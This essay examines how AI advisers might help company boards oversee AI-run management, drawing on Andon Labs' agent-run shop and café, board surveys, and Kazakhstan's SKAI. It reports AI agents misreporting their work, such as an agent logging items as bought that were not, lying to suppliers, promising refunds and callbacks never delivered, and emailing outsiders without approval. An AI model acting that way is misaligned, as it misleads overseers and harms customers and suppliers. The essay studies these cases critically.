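# AI advisers for company boards as a check on AI-run management

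## How do directors learn what management is doing, and what changes when AI runs management?

A board-side AI adviser is an AI system that works for a company's directors, not its managers, and helps the directors examine what the managers report and propose. It responds to an old problem in corporate governance. Directors have to judge managers who know far more about the company than they do, and most of what directors know comes from those same managers. The problem may get worse under AI-run management, where AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions that human executives would otherwise make. An agent here is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending emails or placing orders, with little human direction.

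### The board and its papers

The shareholders who own a large company are too many and too scattered to run it, so they elect a board of directors, often about ten people. The board appoints a chief executive and leaves that person and the managers below to run the business. Most directors of a large listed company are outsiders with other work to do, perhaps a retired finance chief or the head of a firm in another industry, and they may meet only six or eight times a year.

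A board monitors management and advises it. As monitors, the directors check the accounts, set the chief executive's pay, approve or block the largest decisions, and replace a chief executive who is failing. As an adviser, a director who has built factories in Brazil can warn a chief executive about what tends to go wrong there. The two jobs conflict a little, because a chief executive who shares a worry to get advice also gives the board a reason for doubt.

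For both jobs the board depends on what management tells it. In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) describe how management presents information at scheduled board and committee meetings, and directors respond with questions and requests for more. Much of that information arrives beforehand in board papers, which are reports and proposals written by management. Managers also choose the topics and figures. For some matters the board hires a consultant, a banker or an auditor to get an outside view. The law generally lets directors rely on what management gives them unless there are red flags. Larcker and colleagues think the arrangement fails too often, and they cite a Deloitte study from about twenty years ago that found a mismatch between the information directors considered important to a company's performance and the information they received.

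Management usually knows more about the company than the board does, a gap economists call an information asymmetry. Suppose that Alder, a fictional maker of industrial pumps, can buy a smaller rival, Brook, for $200 million. Brook earns $20 million a year, so the price is ten times its annual profit. Alder's executives have spent four months on the deal, touring plants and talking to customers, and the head of sales now suspects that Brook's largest customer will not renew its contract in the spring. That customer accounts for $8 million of Brook's profit, and without it Alder would be paying nearly seventeen times annual profit.

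A week before the vote, the directors get sixty pages of material. The contract's end date is in an appendix. The hunch isn't included, because it was only a hunch and the chief executive wants the deal. Nobody has lied, and a director who asked which customers might leave would probably get an honest answer, but someone has to think of the question. The investment bank on the deal is unlikely to raise doubts, since it starts from Alder's own forecasts and may collect most of its fee only if the sale goes through.

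### How far AI-run management has come

The best-documented attempts to have AI run a business come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to manage. It first had an agent run a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, in an experiment called Project Vend. In April 2026 it opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

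*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop run by an AI agent named Luna, which is built on Anthropic's model Claude. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and the single goal of running a profitable store. Luna created the branding, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, found an artist to paint a mural, and chose the employees. It also uses email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article drawing on TIME, puts the loss at almost $40,000 over five months.

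Luna's known buying mistakes are mundane. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one in which it overordered candles. Luna also told Sherwood News by phone (*We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*) that it had kept reordering bottled water until someone at Andon Labs asked it to consider whether the shop needed any, since the shop had a tap.

A dismissal shows more about oversight. Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a staff handbook that called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in thirty days and dismissal for further lateness. The handbook then dropped out of the agent's memory. One employee was late to 17 of 23 shifts, once opening the shop 68 minutes late, and Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder. Luna issued warnings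 and arranged extra training, but took no further action for months.

Eventually people at Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Even then, it first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after a staff member mentioned the earlier warnings and prompted it again, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna then proposed hiring a replacement who had missed the first interview, which Andon Labs thought hasty, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee* (Barmann, 2026). A remaining employee told a reporter for Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" and that the job was the easiest he had ever had.

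The café's agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. It started with a little over $21,000 and instructions to run the place profitably, be friendly, work out the details by itself and ask for any new tools it needed. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café later passed a Swedish labor inspection, although Mona often messaged staff outside working hours.

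Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café, and 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see. On other days, Mona missed the bakeries' deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order falls outside that window, the agent has no trace of it.

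At the time of AP's report, the café had made about $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left, though much of the spending was on one-time setup. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that seven months after opening, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the AI model matched or exceeded sales.

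Some of Mona's mistakes affected outsiders. It sent the Stockholm police a sketch of the proposed outdoor seating without ever having seen the street, and the police returned the sketch. It also emailed suppliers under the subject line "EMERGENCY" to undo its mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison objects to this in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), a commentary on Andon Labs' account, and argues that a human should approve any outgoing action that affects other people.

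False statements matter more to a board than surplus napkins. Luna's telephone agent promised callers that the shop would call them back, although Luna cannot make outgoing calls. The Sherwood reporter was one of those still waiting. AP mentions worse conduct in an earlier vending-machine simulation, where an agent promised customers refunds it never issued and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms.

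Humans still did a good deal in both businesses, including serving the coffee and staffing the shop. Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an agent's judgment alone. It also maintains the software, and according to Luna, people there approve large spending and changes to policy or opening hours. They were also the ones who noticed that something had gone wrong in the dismissal.

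The candle shop supports only limited conclusions. Barmann calls it a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and most of the facts come from the company itself. Luna also started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, so its lapses are poor evidence of what the best agents can do now. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is much more positive about the simpler vending business, where he doubts that humans could do much better. He told executives in June that AI could already run a vending-machine company, but guessed that it would be two years before it could run something like Walmart and five for health care, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

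PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that, as of July, another startup, Skyfall AI, planned to buy a small, established software or online retail company for up to $1 million and give its own AI control of the company's pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would keep the legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents, setting up the bank accounts and filing taxes. Skyfall aims to double revenue within six months and says it will publish its failures as well as its successes. Its system simulates many possible decisions and their later effects on the business, which the company considers a better basis for management than a chatbot answering one prompt at a time. The Chinese gaming company NetDragon Websoft had earlier appointed a virtual executive named Tang Yu as a rotating chief executive, an attempt that PYMNTS says fell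 short.

### What changes for directors

Suppose now that AI agents run Alder's pricing, purchasing, hiring and finance, with a chief executive and two or three other humans above them. The directors still meet eight times a year.

The agents work all night. Luna told Sherwood News that it had spent the previous evening reconciling deliveries, analyzing sales, answering vendors and preparing statements for a local artist. At Alder's size, agents working this way could set thousands of new prices and supplier terms between board meetings, and these small decisions can add up to a strategy that nobody proposed. If the agents cut prices slightly every week to win customers from Brook, the directors may find in December that Alder is in a price war they never discussed.

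Boards usually require their approval for any commitment above a threshold, such as $10 million. This works less well when a large decision is made up of hundreds of small ones, or when the AI agent decides which matters are major enough to send to the board, as Luna does.

Directors of an ordinary company can also learn things that aren't in the board papers. They can take the finance chief aside or visit a plant, and a worried manager can come to them. Alder's head of sales had the crucial hunch about Brook, and a director might have heard it over lunch. When AI runs management, directors have fewer people to talk to. Petersson expects top executives to survive, but he told his audience that he "wouldn't think that the COO in the future has that many colleagues". Having fewer people also makes whistleblowing less likely, because it takes a person who sees the wrongdoing, understands it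 and cares enough to report it.

Some human staff would remain, and they can be useful witnesses. The baristas noticed the problem with the eggs, and the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires was worried that Luna was not running the shop profitably. But counter staff see only what arrives at the counter, so they are badly placed to spot a forecast that leaves out a departing customer.

Directors could question the agent at any hour and for as long as they liked, which is more access than most chief executives give them, but they may not be able to rely on its answers. Human managers also write their own reports, but in a human company a sales figure passes through several people on its way to the board, and any of them might query it. An AI agent can take an action, log it and write the report on it, so a single fault can affect all three.

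Lichtenberg describes an Andon Labs agent named Vendo, whose task was to buy supplies for a Fortune conference. About 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters sent it requests before the event. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Anyone supervising the work through Vendo's notes would have believed that those items had been bought.

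Luna's descriptions of its own position are unreliable too. In the Sherwood interview it said "I own and operate Andon Market", but a few answers later it said that Andon Labs fully owns the shop. The Andon Market home page lists Luna as "Owner". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from thirteen days after the shop opened, reported growing revenue, new relationships with artists and a book club. Even if all of that was true, the post would have given a shareholder little warning of a $40,000 loss.

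Information asymmetry normally means that management knows something the board does not. Luna, however, had forgotten the attendance rule in its own handbook and had recorded barely a third of the late arrivals. The facts existed, but neither Luna nor its overseers were aware of them. If a director had asked whether staff were following the rules, Luna could have given a fluent but wrong answer without intending to mislead.

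They did exist, though, and this gives AI-run management an advantage. Human executives settle things in person and on the phone, and later remember the version that suits them. A board can't look up when a sales chief first had a hunch. An agent, however, acts through messages and software commands, and a company can keep all of them. Early headlines said an AI had fired a human, and Stan could correct them because the conversation logs showed who had prompted whom. With similar logs, Alder's directors could look up the day the agents first had signs that Brook's customer might leave, and check whether the forecast in the board papers changed afterwards.

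Logs also have gaps. They hold only what passed through the system, and someone has to decide what to keep and who may read it. The supervisors control the software at Andon Market, but in most companies management does. A year of records from Alder's agents could also easily run to millions of pages, far more than ten part-time directors could read unaided.

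## What would a board's own AI adviser do, and what do boards use today?

A board's AI adviser can read millions of pages, but it can find only what is in the pages it has. Advisers therefore differ mainly in what they can read and how often they read it. They fall roughly into four levels, from least to most powerful.

### Four levels of adviser

A level 1 adviser reads the board papers and suggests questions about them. It can summarize the papers, but connecting facts from different pages is harder and more useful. For example, an appendix to the papers on Alder's purchase of Brook shows that the contract with Brook's largest customer ends in the spring. If another page gives that customer's share of profit, the adviser can suggest asking whether the customer behind 40% of Brook's profit has agreed to renew. It can also reread the papers from earlier deals and point out that, say, the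 last three all missed their forecasts.

This closes the part of the gap that comes from directors having too little time. *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence* (Kamalnath, 2020) cites the Australian case ASIC v Healey, where directors complained that crucial information was buried in a very large board packet. A level 1 adviser might have found it. The adviser can't find what management didn't include, such as the suspicion that Brook's customer will leave, although a pointed question at the meeting may get the head of sales to mention it.

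A level 2 adviser also gathers evidence from outside the company, such as competitors' accounts, market prices and news. Alder's directors could learn what buyers paid for similar pump makers, or that Brook's customer has told its investors it plans to use fewer suppliers. The board would then have this information even if management had missed it or left it out. But outside evidence is patchy. Larcker and colleagues note that private companies disclose much less than listed ones, and that privately sourced figures may contain errors and biases. If Brook and its customer are both private, the adviser may find little about either.

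A level 3 adviser can query the company's source data, meaning the records behind the reports, such as ledgers, contracts, bank statements and system logs. A director can ask a question management didn't expect and get an answer management didn't write. Alder's executives spent four months visiting plants and customers, so the company probably holds notes of those visits and Brook's monthly order figures. If the customer's orders have been falling since the summer, or if the head of sales emailed a colleague about the renewal, the adviser can find that, but it can't find something the head of sales only mentioned over lunch. This access should be more useful under AI-run management, where far fewer conversations go unrecorded.

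Larcker and colleagues think that directors with an AI interface to the whole corporate data repository could find out practically anything that management can. They aren't sure boards would want this. There are legal reasons to restrict directors' access to some of the data, and a director who can look up everything may start to run the company instead of overseeing it.

A level 4 adviser watches continuously and raises alarms. Less powerful advisers respond only when asked, and directors who meet eight times a year may ask too late. If Alder's agents are cutting prices slightly every week, a level 4 adviser could warn the chair in the third week. Without that warning, the board would discover the price war in December. Larcker and colleagues expect audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the accounts, to get surveillance tools that look for weak controls and possible fraud.

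They also expect many red flags. If the adviser checks 20,000 of the agents' decisions a month and wrongly flags one in 200, directors who have other jobs will get 100 false alarms a month. The board can make the adviser less sensitive, but the adviser will then miss more real problems. Ignoring the alarms is also risky, since each one may leave a written trail that increases the directors' own liability.

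An adviser can watch continuously without access to source data. It could follow the news and competitors' results day and night and still miss Alder's price cuts until a customer or competitor mentioned them publicly. A board considering a product should therefore ask both what data it can see and when it checks that data.

### The case for giving boards an adviser

*Using AI in the Boardroom*, by DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz of the accounting firm PwC, starts from the board's dependence on management for information and points out that even diligent managers may leave out context or a competing view. With AI, directors could compare management's account with public disclosures and market data, and could search several years of board papers for trends that nobody had put together for them. Later they might request and analyze data that management had not previously shared. The paper begins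 with levels 1 and 2 of the four levels and looks ahead to something closer to level 3.

Larcker and colleagues also argue that AI would let directors pursue questions that used to be too slow or too expensive to answer. When directors on a pay committee want to compare the chief executive's pay with a different group of companies, they usually have to wait for a consultant to rerun the numbers. With an AI tool, they could try several groups during the meeting. Directors could then look for problems themselves instead of responding to whatever management presents.

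Kamalnath makes a different argument, about directors' willingness to challenge their colleagues. Enron and WorldCom collapsed although most boards of the period had plenty of independent directors. Kamalnath thinks one reason is that the usual definition of independence covered financial ties but not independent thinking. Directors move in the same social circles, serve together for years and become reluctant to challenge their friends. The result is groupthink, where the wish to agree overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. An AI system has no friendships on the board, and it can also help a director who does. A director with private doubts about Brook might not want to accuse the chief executive of overpaying, but could comfortably say that the adviser has raised a question about the customer contract and that the board ought to answer it.

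I think many directors would recognize this part of the case, and it doesn't require a brilliant adviser.

A fairly obvious question will do, provided that a director can point to somebody else as its source.

Kamalnath proposes cancer care as a model for boards. Oncologists at Manipal Hospital in India consulted IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked possible treatments for a patient and cited the studies behind each one. In one case it ranked an oral drug first where doctors would usually have considered chemotherapy. The doctors could read the studies and decide for themselves, and Kamalnath wants directors to be able to examine an AI adviser's reasons in the same way. But Watson had sometimes recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments, according to IBM's internal documents.

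Kamalnath also describes ways an adviser could lose its independence. A system that learns from past board decisions may learn the biases in them, and a technology officer who is close to top management may introduce management's biases or fail to remove them. In the simplest version of the proposal, management enters the data. Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers worries that an AI tool could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely heavily on it but few of them understand it (Birchall 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*).

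Managers can use AI too. Larcker and colleagues describe executives rehearsing a presentation by privately asking an AI system for the greatest weaknesses in their arguments. Birchall reports that, according to the head of the board software company Diligent, some executives already build digital replicas of colleagues to practice difficult boardroom discussions. At Alder, such a rehearsal might prompt the chief executive to deal with the contract honestly in the papers, or it might equally help the chief executive prepare a smooth answer to the one question that could have stopped the deal.

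PwC's suggested safeguards could weaken the adviser if they let management see the directors' prompts. DeNicola and colleagues want the board to develop its rules for AI with the chief executive. They also want it to pass any discrepancy between the AI's findings and management's figures to a designated manager, ideally before the meeting, which is sensible when the discrepancy is a simple mistake. They further suggest that company lawyers consider whether management should review the directors' prompts. A chief executive who can read those prompts knows which subjects the directors are examining and which they aren't.

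All three works base their arguments on how boards operate, and none reports a trial of an adviser. They make a good case that directors lack information and that AI could supply some of it, but they don't show that directors would then catch more of management's mistakes.

### What directors report using

Four surveys from 2025 and 2026 give very different impressions of how many boards use AI. One is PwC's. The others are Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, which reports a survey done with Diligent's research institute; OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026); and Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), a joint project with the Society for Corporate Governance.

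| Survey | Who answered | Main finding on use | Surveyor's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeNicola and colleagues | 556 directors | 35% said their boards had brought AI into their oversight work | Accounting and consulting |
| Corporate Board Member | 104 directors of US public companies | 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months | A publication for directors, with a seller of board software |
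| OnBoard | 531 governance professionals, including directors, chief executives and administrators | 92% of the directors had used AI for board work in the past six months | Board software |
| Deloitte | Mostly company secretaries and lawyers, at 92 public and 14 private companies | 71% at public companies did not know whether their boards had used AI for meetings | Accounting and consulting, with a professional association |

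Much of the disagreement comes from what the surveys asked and whom they asked. A director who once asked ChatGPT to explain a term in the board papers counts as a user in the Diligent and OnBoard surveys. PwC asked about the board's use of AI in its oversight role, and one director's use doesn't make it a board practice. Deloitte's respondents were mostly company secretaries, who organize meetings and advise the company on governance but can't see what directors do privately. So 82% of directors could well be using AI while most company secretaries don't know whether they do.

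The surveys' timing also matters. PwC published its results in October 2025, while Deloitte and OnBoard collected theirs in the spring of 2026. In the Diligent survey, use rose from 66% in September 2025 to 82%. The samples differ too. OnBoard's includes nonprofits, where one person may be a director, an administrator and an executive. The most common use of AI among nonprofit directors is writing minutes, while among commercial directors it is summarizing materials, at 62%.

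In their surveys, Diligent and OnBoard both draw attention to directors putting confidential papers into consumer chatbots, a problem that the board software they sell is meant to solve. It is unclear how often this happens. In the Diligent survey, 49% of directors had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case of anyone entering board materials into a tool outside the approved environment. OnBoard also emphasizes that boards with an enforced AI policy rate themselves as more effective. But only 32 respondents were on such boards, and OnBoard acknowledges that these boards are more likely to be large and corporate, which could explain some of the difference.

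The surveys agree more closely on what directors do with AI, and most of it belongs to levels 1 and 2. Roughly 30% of the directors in the Corporate Board Member survey had used it to summarize board books or meeting materials, and 45% to prepare for discussions or to compare the company with its peers and market. Risk committee members were more likely to use it to challenge management. Among them, 37% had used it to draft or refine questions for managers, compared with 20% of other directors. Deloitte found that 47% of public companies did not expressly support the use of AI in board work. Some of its respondents' comments also suggest that part of the reported use was by managers and governance staff preparing the papers, and so helped management rather than directors.

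Half of the respondents to OnBoard's survey said AI had made preparing board materials more efficient, and 43% said it had improved the minutes. Only 7% reported stronger risk identification and governance oversight. These are opinions, and a board can't easily count the bad decisions it avoided, but 7% is still low for a survey by a company that sells AI to boards.

Individual directors have found better uses. Birchall mentions a director at a company that makes many acquisitions who asks the AI to argue against every deal. This would suit Alder well, because the adviser would look for the weakest part of the case for Brook and no director would have to be the one to object. The exercise is still level 1 if the adviser has only the sixty pages to work with.

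### Systems made for the boardroom

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom activities. Executives and directors reportedly both use it to plan agendas and do analysis before important meetings, so it isn't the board's own adviser.

Diligent's *Meet your AI Board Member* describes a system that comes closer. It connects to a company's past board packs, resolutions and committee minutes, and combines them with the public record. In Diligent's example, a director uses it to review a 400-page pack in minutes and arrives with questions for management. The system cites its sources and logs the director's queries. Between meetings it monitors news and earnings reports, points out risks and follows up on unfinished business, so it could remind Alder's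 board that management promised a review of supplier contracts in March and never delivered one.

Directors can also choose an expert profile, such as activist investor, audit, cyber or geopolitical risk. A profile changes only the AI's point of view. An AI activist investor might criticize the price of Brook more harshly than an ordinary chatbot would, but it would have the same papers about the company. According to Diligent's description, the product combines levels 1 and 2 with continuous monitoring of outside news. It doesn't offer the access to ledgers and logs that defines level 3.

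Diligent is offering AI Board Member to a small group of directors through an early access program, so these are a maker's claims about a new product. Its rival OnBoard opposes the idea of an AI board member and argues that software should help the directors a board already has. Diligent's head told Birchall about a customer, a chief executive, who wanted to replace a couple of directors with AI and asked whether it could cost half as much, in order to "make them nervous". The remark was partly a joke, but it is still a little worrying when the person most eager to buy the board's adviser is the chief executive, whom the adviser is supposed to help the board watch.

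Kazakhstan's sovereign fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further and gave an AI system a vote on its board. The fund is a state holding company with stakes in oil, gas, uranium, railways and power, and it managed about $88 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to *What Is Samruk-Kazyna?* (Yermasheva, 2026). The government is the only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs the board. In October 2025 the fund presented the system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), as an independent digital member of the board. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyzes regulatory documents, the board's decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated.

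SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. Kazakhstan created the model with the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*. The system runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company that the fund controls. This keeps the data inside the country. Although SKAI is described as an independent member, it relies on the fund for its documents and on one of the fund's companies for its hardware, ties that would make it hard for a human director to pass as independent.

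*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of SKAI's first meeting, gives some idea of what SKAI contributed. Board members asked how efficiently projects were progressing, and the chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, replied that the financial indicators showed steady improvement. The prime minister stressed the importance of supporting domestic producers. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them over nine months had risen by 75% from the same period a year earlier, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and that the fund would comfortably exceed its plan for the year. All of this may have been correct, but management would happily have reported such good news itself, and the account contains no example of SKAI challenging a figure.

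Birchall reports that, according to the chief executive, SKAI voted on every item at that meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says that the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* discusses whether SKAI's presence could expose the board's decisions to challenge in court. The vote adds little to oversight. Kamalnath recounts that when a Hong Kong venture capital firm gave an algorithm called VITAL a vote in 2014, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey called it a gimmick, no different from the board voting on an algorithm's suggestion.

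The fund is also building a data platform, SKAI Data, that could matter more. Samruk-Kazyna's *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, its annual report for 2025, says the digital member had taken part in six board meetings, and separately describes a pilot of SKAI Data. The platform collects production figures from the fund's companies in near real time, and the pilot tested tools for spotting deviations in them. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* adds that the platform also covers financial indicators, with four companies connected and the rest due to follow during 2026. A digital member with access to all this would be close to level 3, and perhaps level 4 if it raised alarms by itself.

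However, SKAI is also the name of the AI system that the fund's managers use. The fund plans to combine its assistants for procurement, finance, investment and other work into a single SKAI assistant, and within two years it wants AI to take part in 70% of management decisions. If the digital board member uses the same data and software as those assistants, it will be reviewing decisions that closely related systems helped to make.

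In November 2026 Kazakhstan's anti-corruption service detained Zhakupov on suspicion of a corruption-related offense. The authorities have not disclosed the details, and no court has found him guilty, Yermasheva reports. Nobody outside the investigation can therefore say whether the documents available to SKAI contained any sign of a problem. The prime minister promised stronger board oversight and better internal audits in response. A new chief executive took over on December 1, and the government has a month to draft proposals for reforming the fund, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026).

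## Did giving boards their own human staff and advisers work?

The idea of giving directors their own analysts is more than fifty years old. Few companies have tried it with permanent staff, so most of the evidence comes from the outside advisers boards have used for decades, mainly pay consultants and auditors. That evidence only modestly supports the claim that an adviser who formally works for the board will make the board tougher.

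### Goldberg's request at TWA

Arthur Goldberg had been US labor secretary, a Supreme Court justice and ambassador to the United Nations before he became an outside director of the airline TWA. In 1972 he asked the board to set up a committee of outside directors to oversee the company's operations, with a small staff of experts who answered to the directors and the money to pay them. He complained that outside directors saw the company only through material management had selected. TWA turned him down, and he resigned that October.

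Cost probably doesn't explain the refusal, since a handful of experts would have been a small expense for a national airline. The makeup of boards at the time may explain it. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) describes the traditional board of the 1950s and 1960s as part of the chief executive's team, filled with company officers, trusted friends, and people from the company's law firm or bank. If TWA's board was similar, Goldberg was asking management's allies to pay for experts who would act as a check on management.

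Boards have since become far more independent. By the 2000s, the chief executive was often the only manager on the board of a large American company. The way boards get information has changed much less. Davis (2019) points out in *Closing the Information Gap* that the typical board still has no dedicated staff and relies on a company secretary or general counsel who works for management.

Davis gives three exceptions. The insurer AIG appointed separate secretaries for the board and the company after the financial crisis. BP enlarged its board's own secretariat after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Nissan promised an office of the board after the fall of its chief, Carlos Ghosn. Board meetings under Ghosn had lasted an average of 19 minutes. Davis, who advised the committee on Nissan's reforms, doesn't report whether any of these boards then caught more of management's mistakes. Any improvement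 would be hard to attribute to the new staff, because a company recovering from a disaster usually changes its executives, controls and directors at about the same time.

### Three later designs

Some directors already have good analysts supporting them. An activist hedge fund, which buys a stake in a company and presses for changes, may put its own nominee on the board and supply that person with research. Nili and Kastiel (2017), in *Captured Boards*, call such a nominee a "super director". The other directors can benefit from the research too, but it comes from a shareholder with its own aims, which may be short-term. Davis worries that ordinary directors then depend on two better-informed groups, the activists and the executives.

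Nili and Kastiel therefore propose a "board suite", an office within the board that collects information independently and gives it to every director. Alder's board suite could start researching Brook as soon as the chief executive mentioned a possible purchase. Its analysts might call people in the pump trade, hear that Brook's largest customer was unhappy, and send the directors their own memo alongside management's sixty pages. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Paper Explores Use of "Super Directors" to Improve Board Access to Information* (2017) also lists simpler measures from their article, such as paying the lead independent director to spend more time on the company and letting directors serve longer.

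Gilson and Gordon want to change the directors themselves as well as the support they get. They think today's directors have too little information, too few resources and too little personal stake in the result. Under their proposal, Board 3.0, some directors would work much as they do now, while a few others would sit on a strategy review committee and examine management's plans and performance. An internal strategic analysis office would work for this committee, which could also hire outside consultants. The committee's members would be in mid-career and paid mainly in long-term company stock. They would serve limited terms so that they didn't grow too close to management.

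The model comes from private equity firms, which buy companies, try to improve them and sell them. The board of such a company rarely has more than six members and sometimes meets every week. One or two of the directors worked on the purchase and know exactly what was supposed to make it profitable. The firm's analysts can use the company's internal information, and its staff may spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. The board can also fire the chief executive.

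Gilson and Gordon infer from private equity's success that this kind of board works. They acknowledge that borrowing and tax advantages produced much of the industry's early profit, but argue that these advantages have since shrunk. But the private equity firm also controls the company, and the firm's people stand to make or lose a great deal of money. A listed company that copied only the analysts would lack an owner with both the power and a strong reason to act on their findings.

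Bainbridge and Henderson, both law professors, would replace the individual directors with a firm, which they call a board service provider. They argue that boards don't grow with companies. For example, JPMorgan grew from 9,662 employees in 1976 to 252,539 in 2017, according to Gilson and Gordon, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. Adding directors wouldn't help much, since it is "hard to imagine a group of 400 people making decisions", as Henderson says in University of Chicago Law School's *Replacing the Board*. A board service provider could instead put as many specialists on a problem as it needed. Alder might hire one the way it hires an auditor, and the firm would then send accountants and pump engineers to examine Brook before casting the board's vote.

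A firm also has more to lose than a retired executive. In *Boards-R-Us*, Bainbridge expects courts to be more willing to hold a firm liable than individual directors, who are part-time amateurs with limited wealth. Investors could also compare the records of competing providers.

Gilson and Gordon object that management would probably choose the board service provider, and that the provider's staff would depend on keeping the client. They compare the provider to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. When an Andersen client disagreed with the firm's national experts on accounting, the regional partner had the final say, and that partner's pay depended on keeping the client. Henderson and Bainbridge, in *Boards-R-Us*, concede that companies could also use a provider to increase managers' power. They consider their design neutral on who should hold power, which is a serious weakness if the aim is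 to watch management.

### Cost, mistrust and a second bureaucracy

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for big companies. If three analysts cost Alder $900,000 a year, that would be less than half of one percent of the price of Brook, so the office would pay for itself if it prevented one bad acquisition of that size in a century. For a company with $5 million in sales, the same office would cost too much. Davis suggests that boards without a full office could keep a lawyer or financial expert on retainer, and Gilson and Gordon would make Board 3.0 optional, for companies complicated enough to justify it.

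Mistrust is harder to deal with. Executives may see a board's analysts as investigators and grow guarded with them. In an economic model by Adams and Ferreira (2005), a chief executive may tell a tough board less, even though that means getting worse advice. At Alder, the head of sales might mention the hunch about Brook's customer to a friendly director over lunch, but not to an analyst who would put it in a memo.

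Gilson and Gordon accept that the directors they propose would cause friction by questioning the strategy, but think better decisions could outweigh it. They also see a reason for a confident chief executive to want such a board. When an activist attacks a strategy that will take years to pay off, shareholders have little reason to trust directors who know only what management told them. Directors who had examined the strategy with their own analysts could defend it more convincingly. This argument works for an honest chief executive with a good plan, but one with a bad plan would prefer the old board. Because the arrangement is optional, the companies that need it most may be the least likely to adopt it.

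The board's office could also become a second bureaucracy. Its analysts would ask the finance department for figures it had already prepared in another form, and would write more papers for directors who already have too many. Lipton and Lorsch (1992), in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance*, observed that most independent directors worried about the amount and complexity of their information, not a lack of it. *Board Overload*, a forthcoming law review article, describes the same problem today and says that tired directors, even capable ones, fall back on rules of thumb and lose the motivation to learn about unfamiliar subjects.

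More paper would clearly make this worse, but a good office could reduce the reading. If Alder's analysts turned the sixty pages into one page with two questions about the customer contract, the directors would have more to ask. But the directors would then depend on the analysts to choose the right two questions. An office that leaves something out can mislead the board as badly as management can, although it has less reason to.

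Davis mentions another objection, that the staff might still rely on management for their information. None of the three designs fully removes this problem. Analysts can talk to customers and read competitors' accounts, but Alder's managers control its order book and internal forecasts from day to day.

### Pay consultants and auditors

Pay consultants are a useful test because boards have hired them for years and the outcome can be measured. A consultant compares the chief executive's pay with pay at similar companies and recommends a package. If management hires the consultant, the consultant is advising on the pay of the client's boss, so one would expect pay to be lower when the board does the hiring.

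Murphy and Sandino (2010), in *Executive Pay and "Independent" Compensation Consultants*, found instead that chief executives at the American companies they studied earned more where the consultant worked for the board than where the consultant worked for management. This surprised them. Their other main finding was closer to what critics had predicted. In both the United States and Canada, pay was higher where the consultant also sold the company other services, perhaps because such a consultant is reluctant to upset the executives who buy those services.

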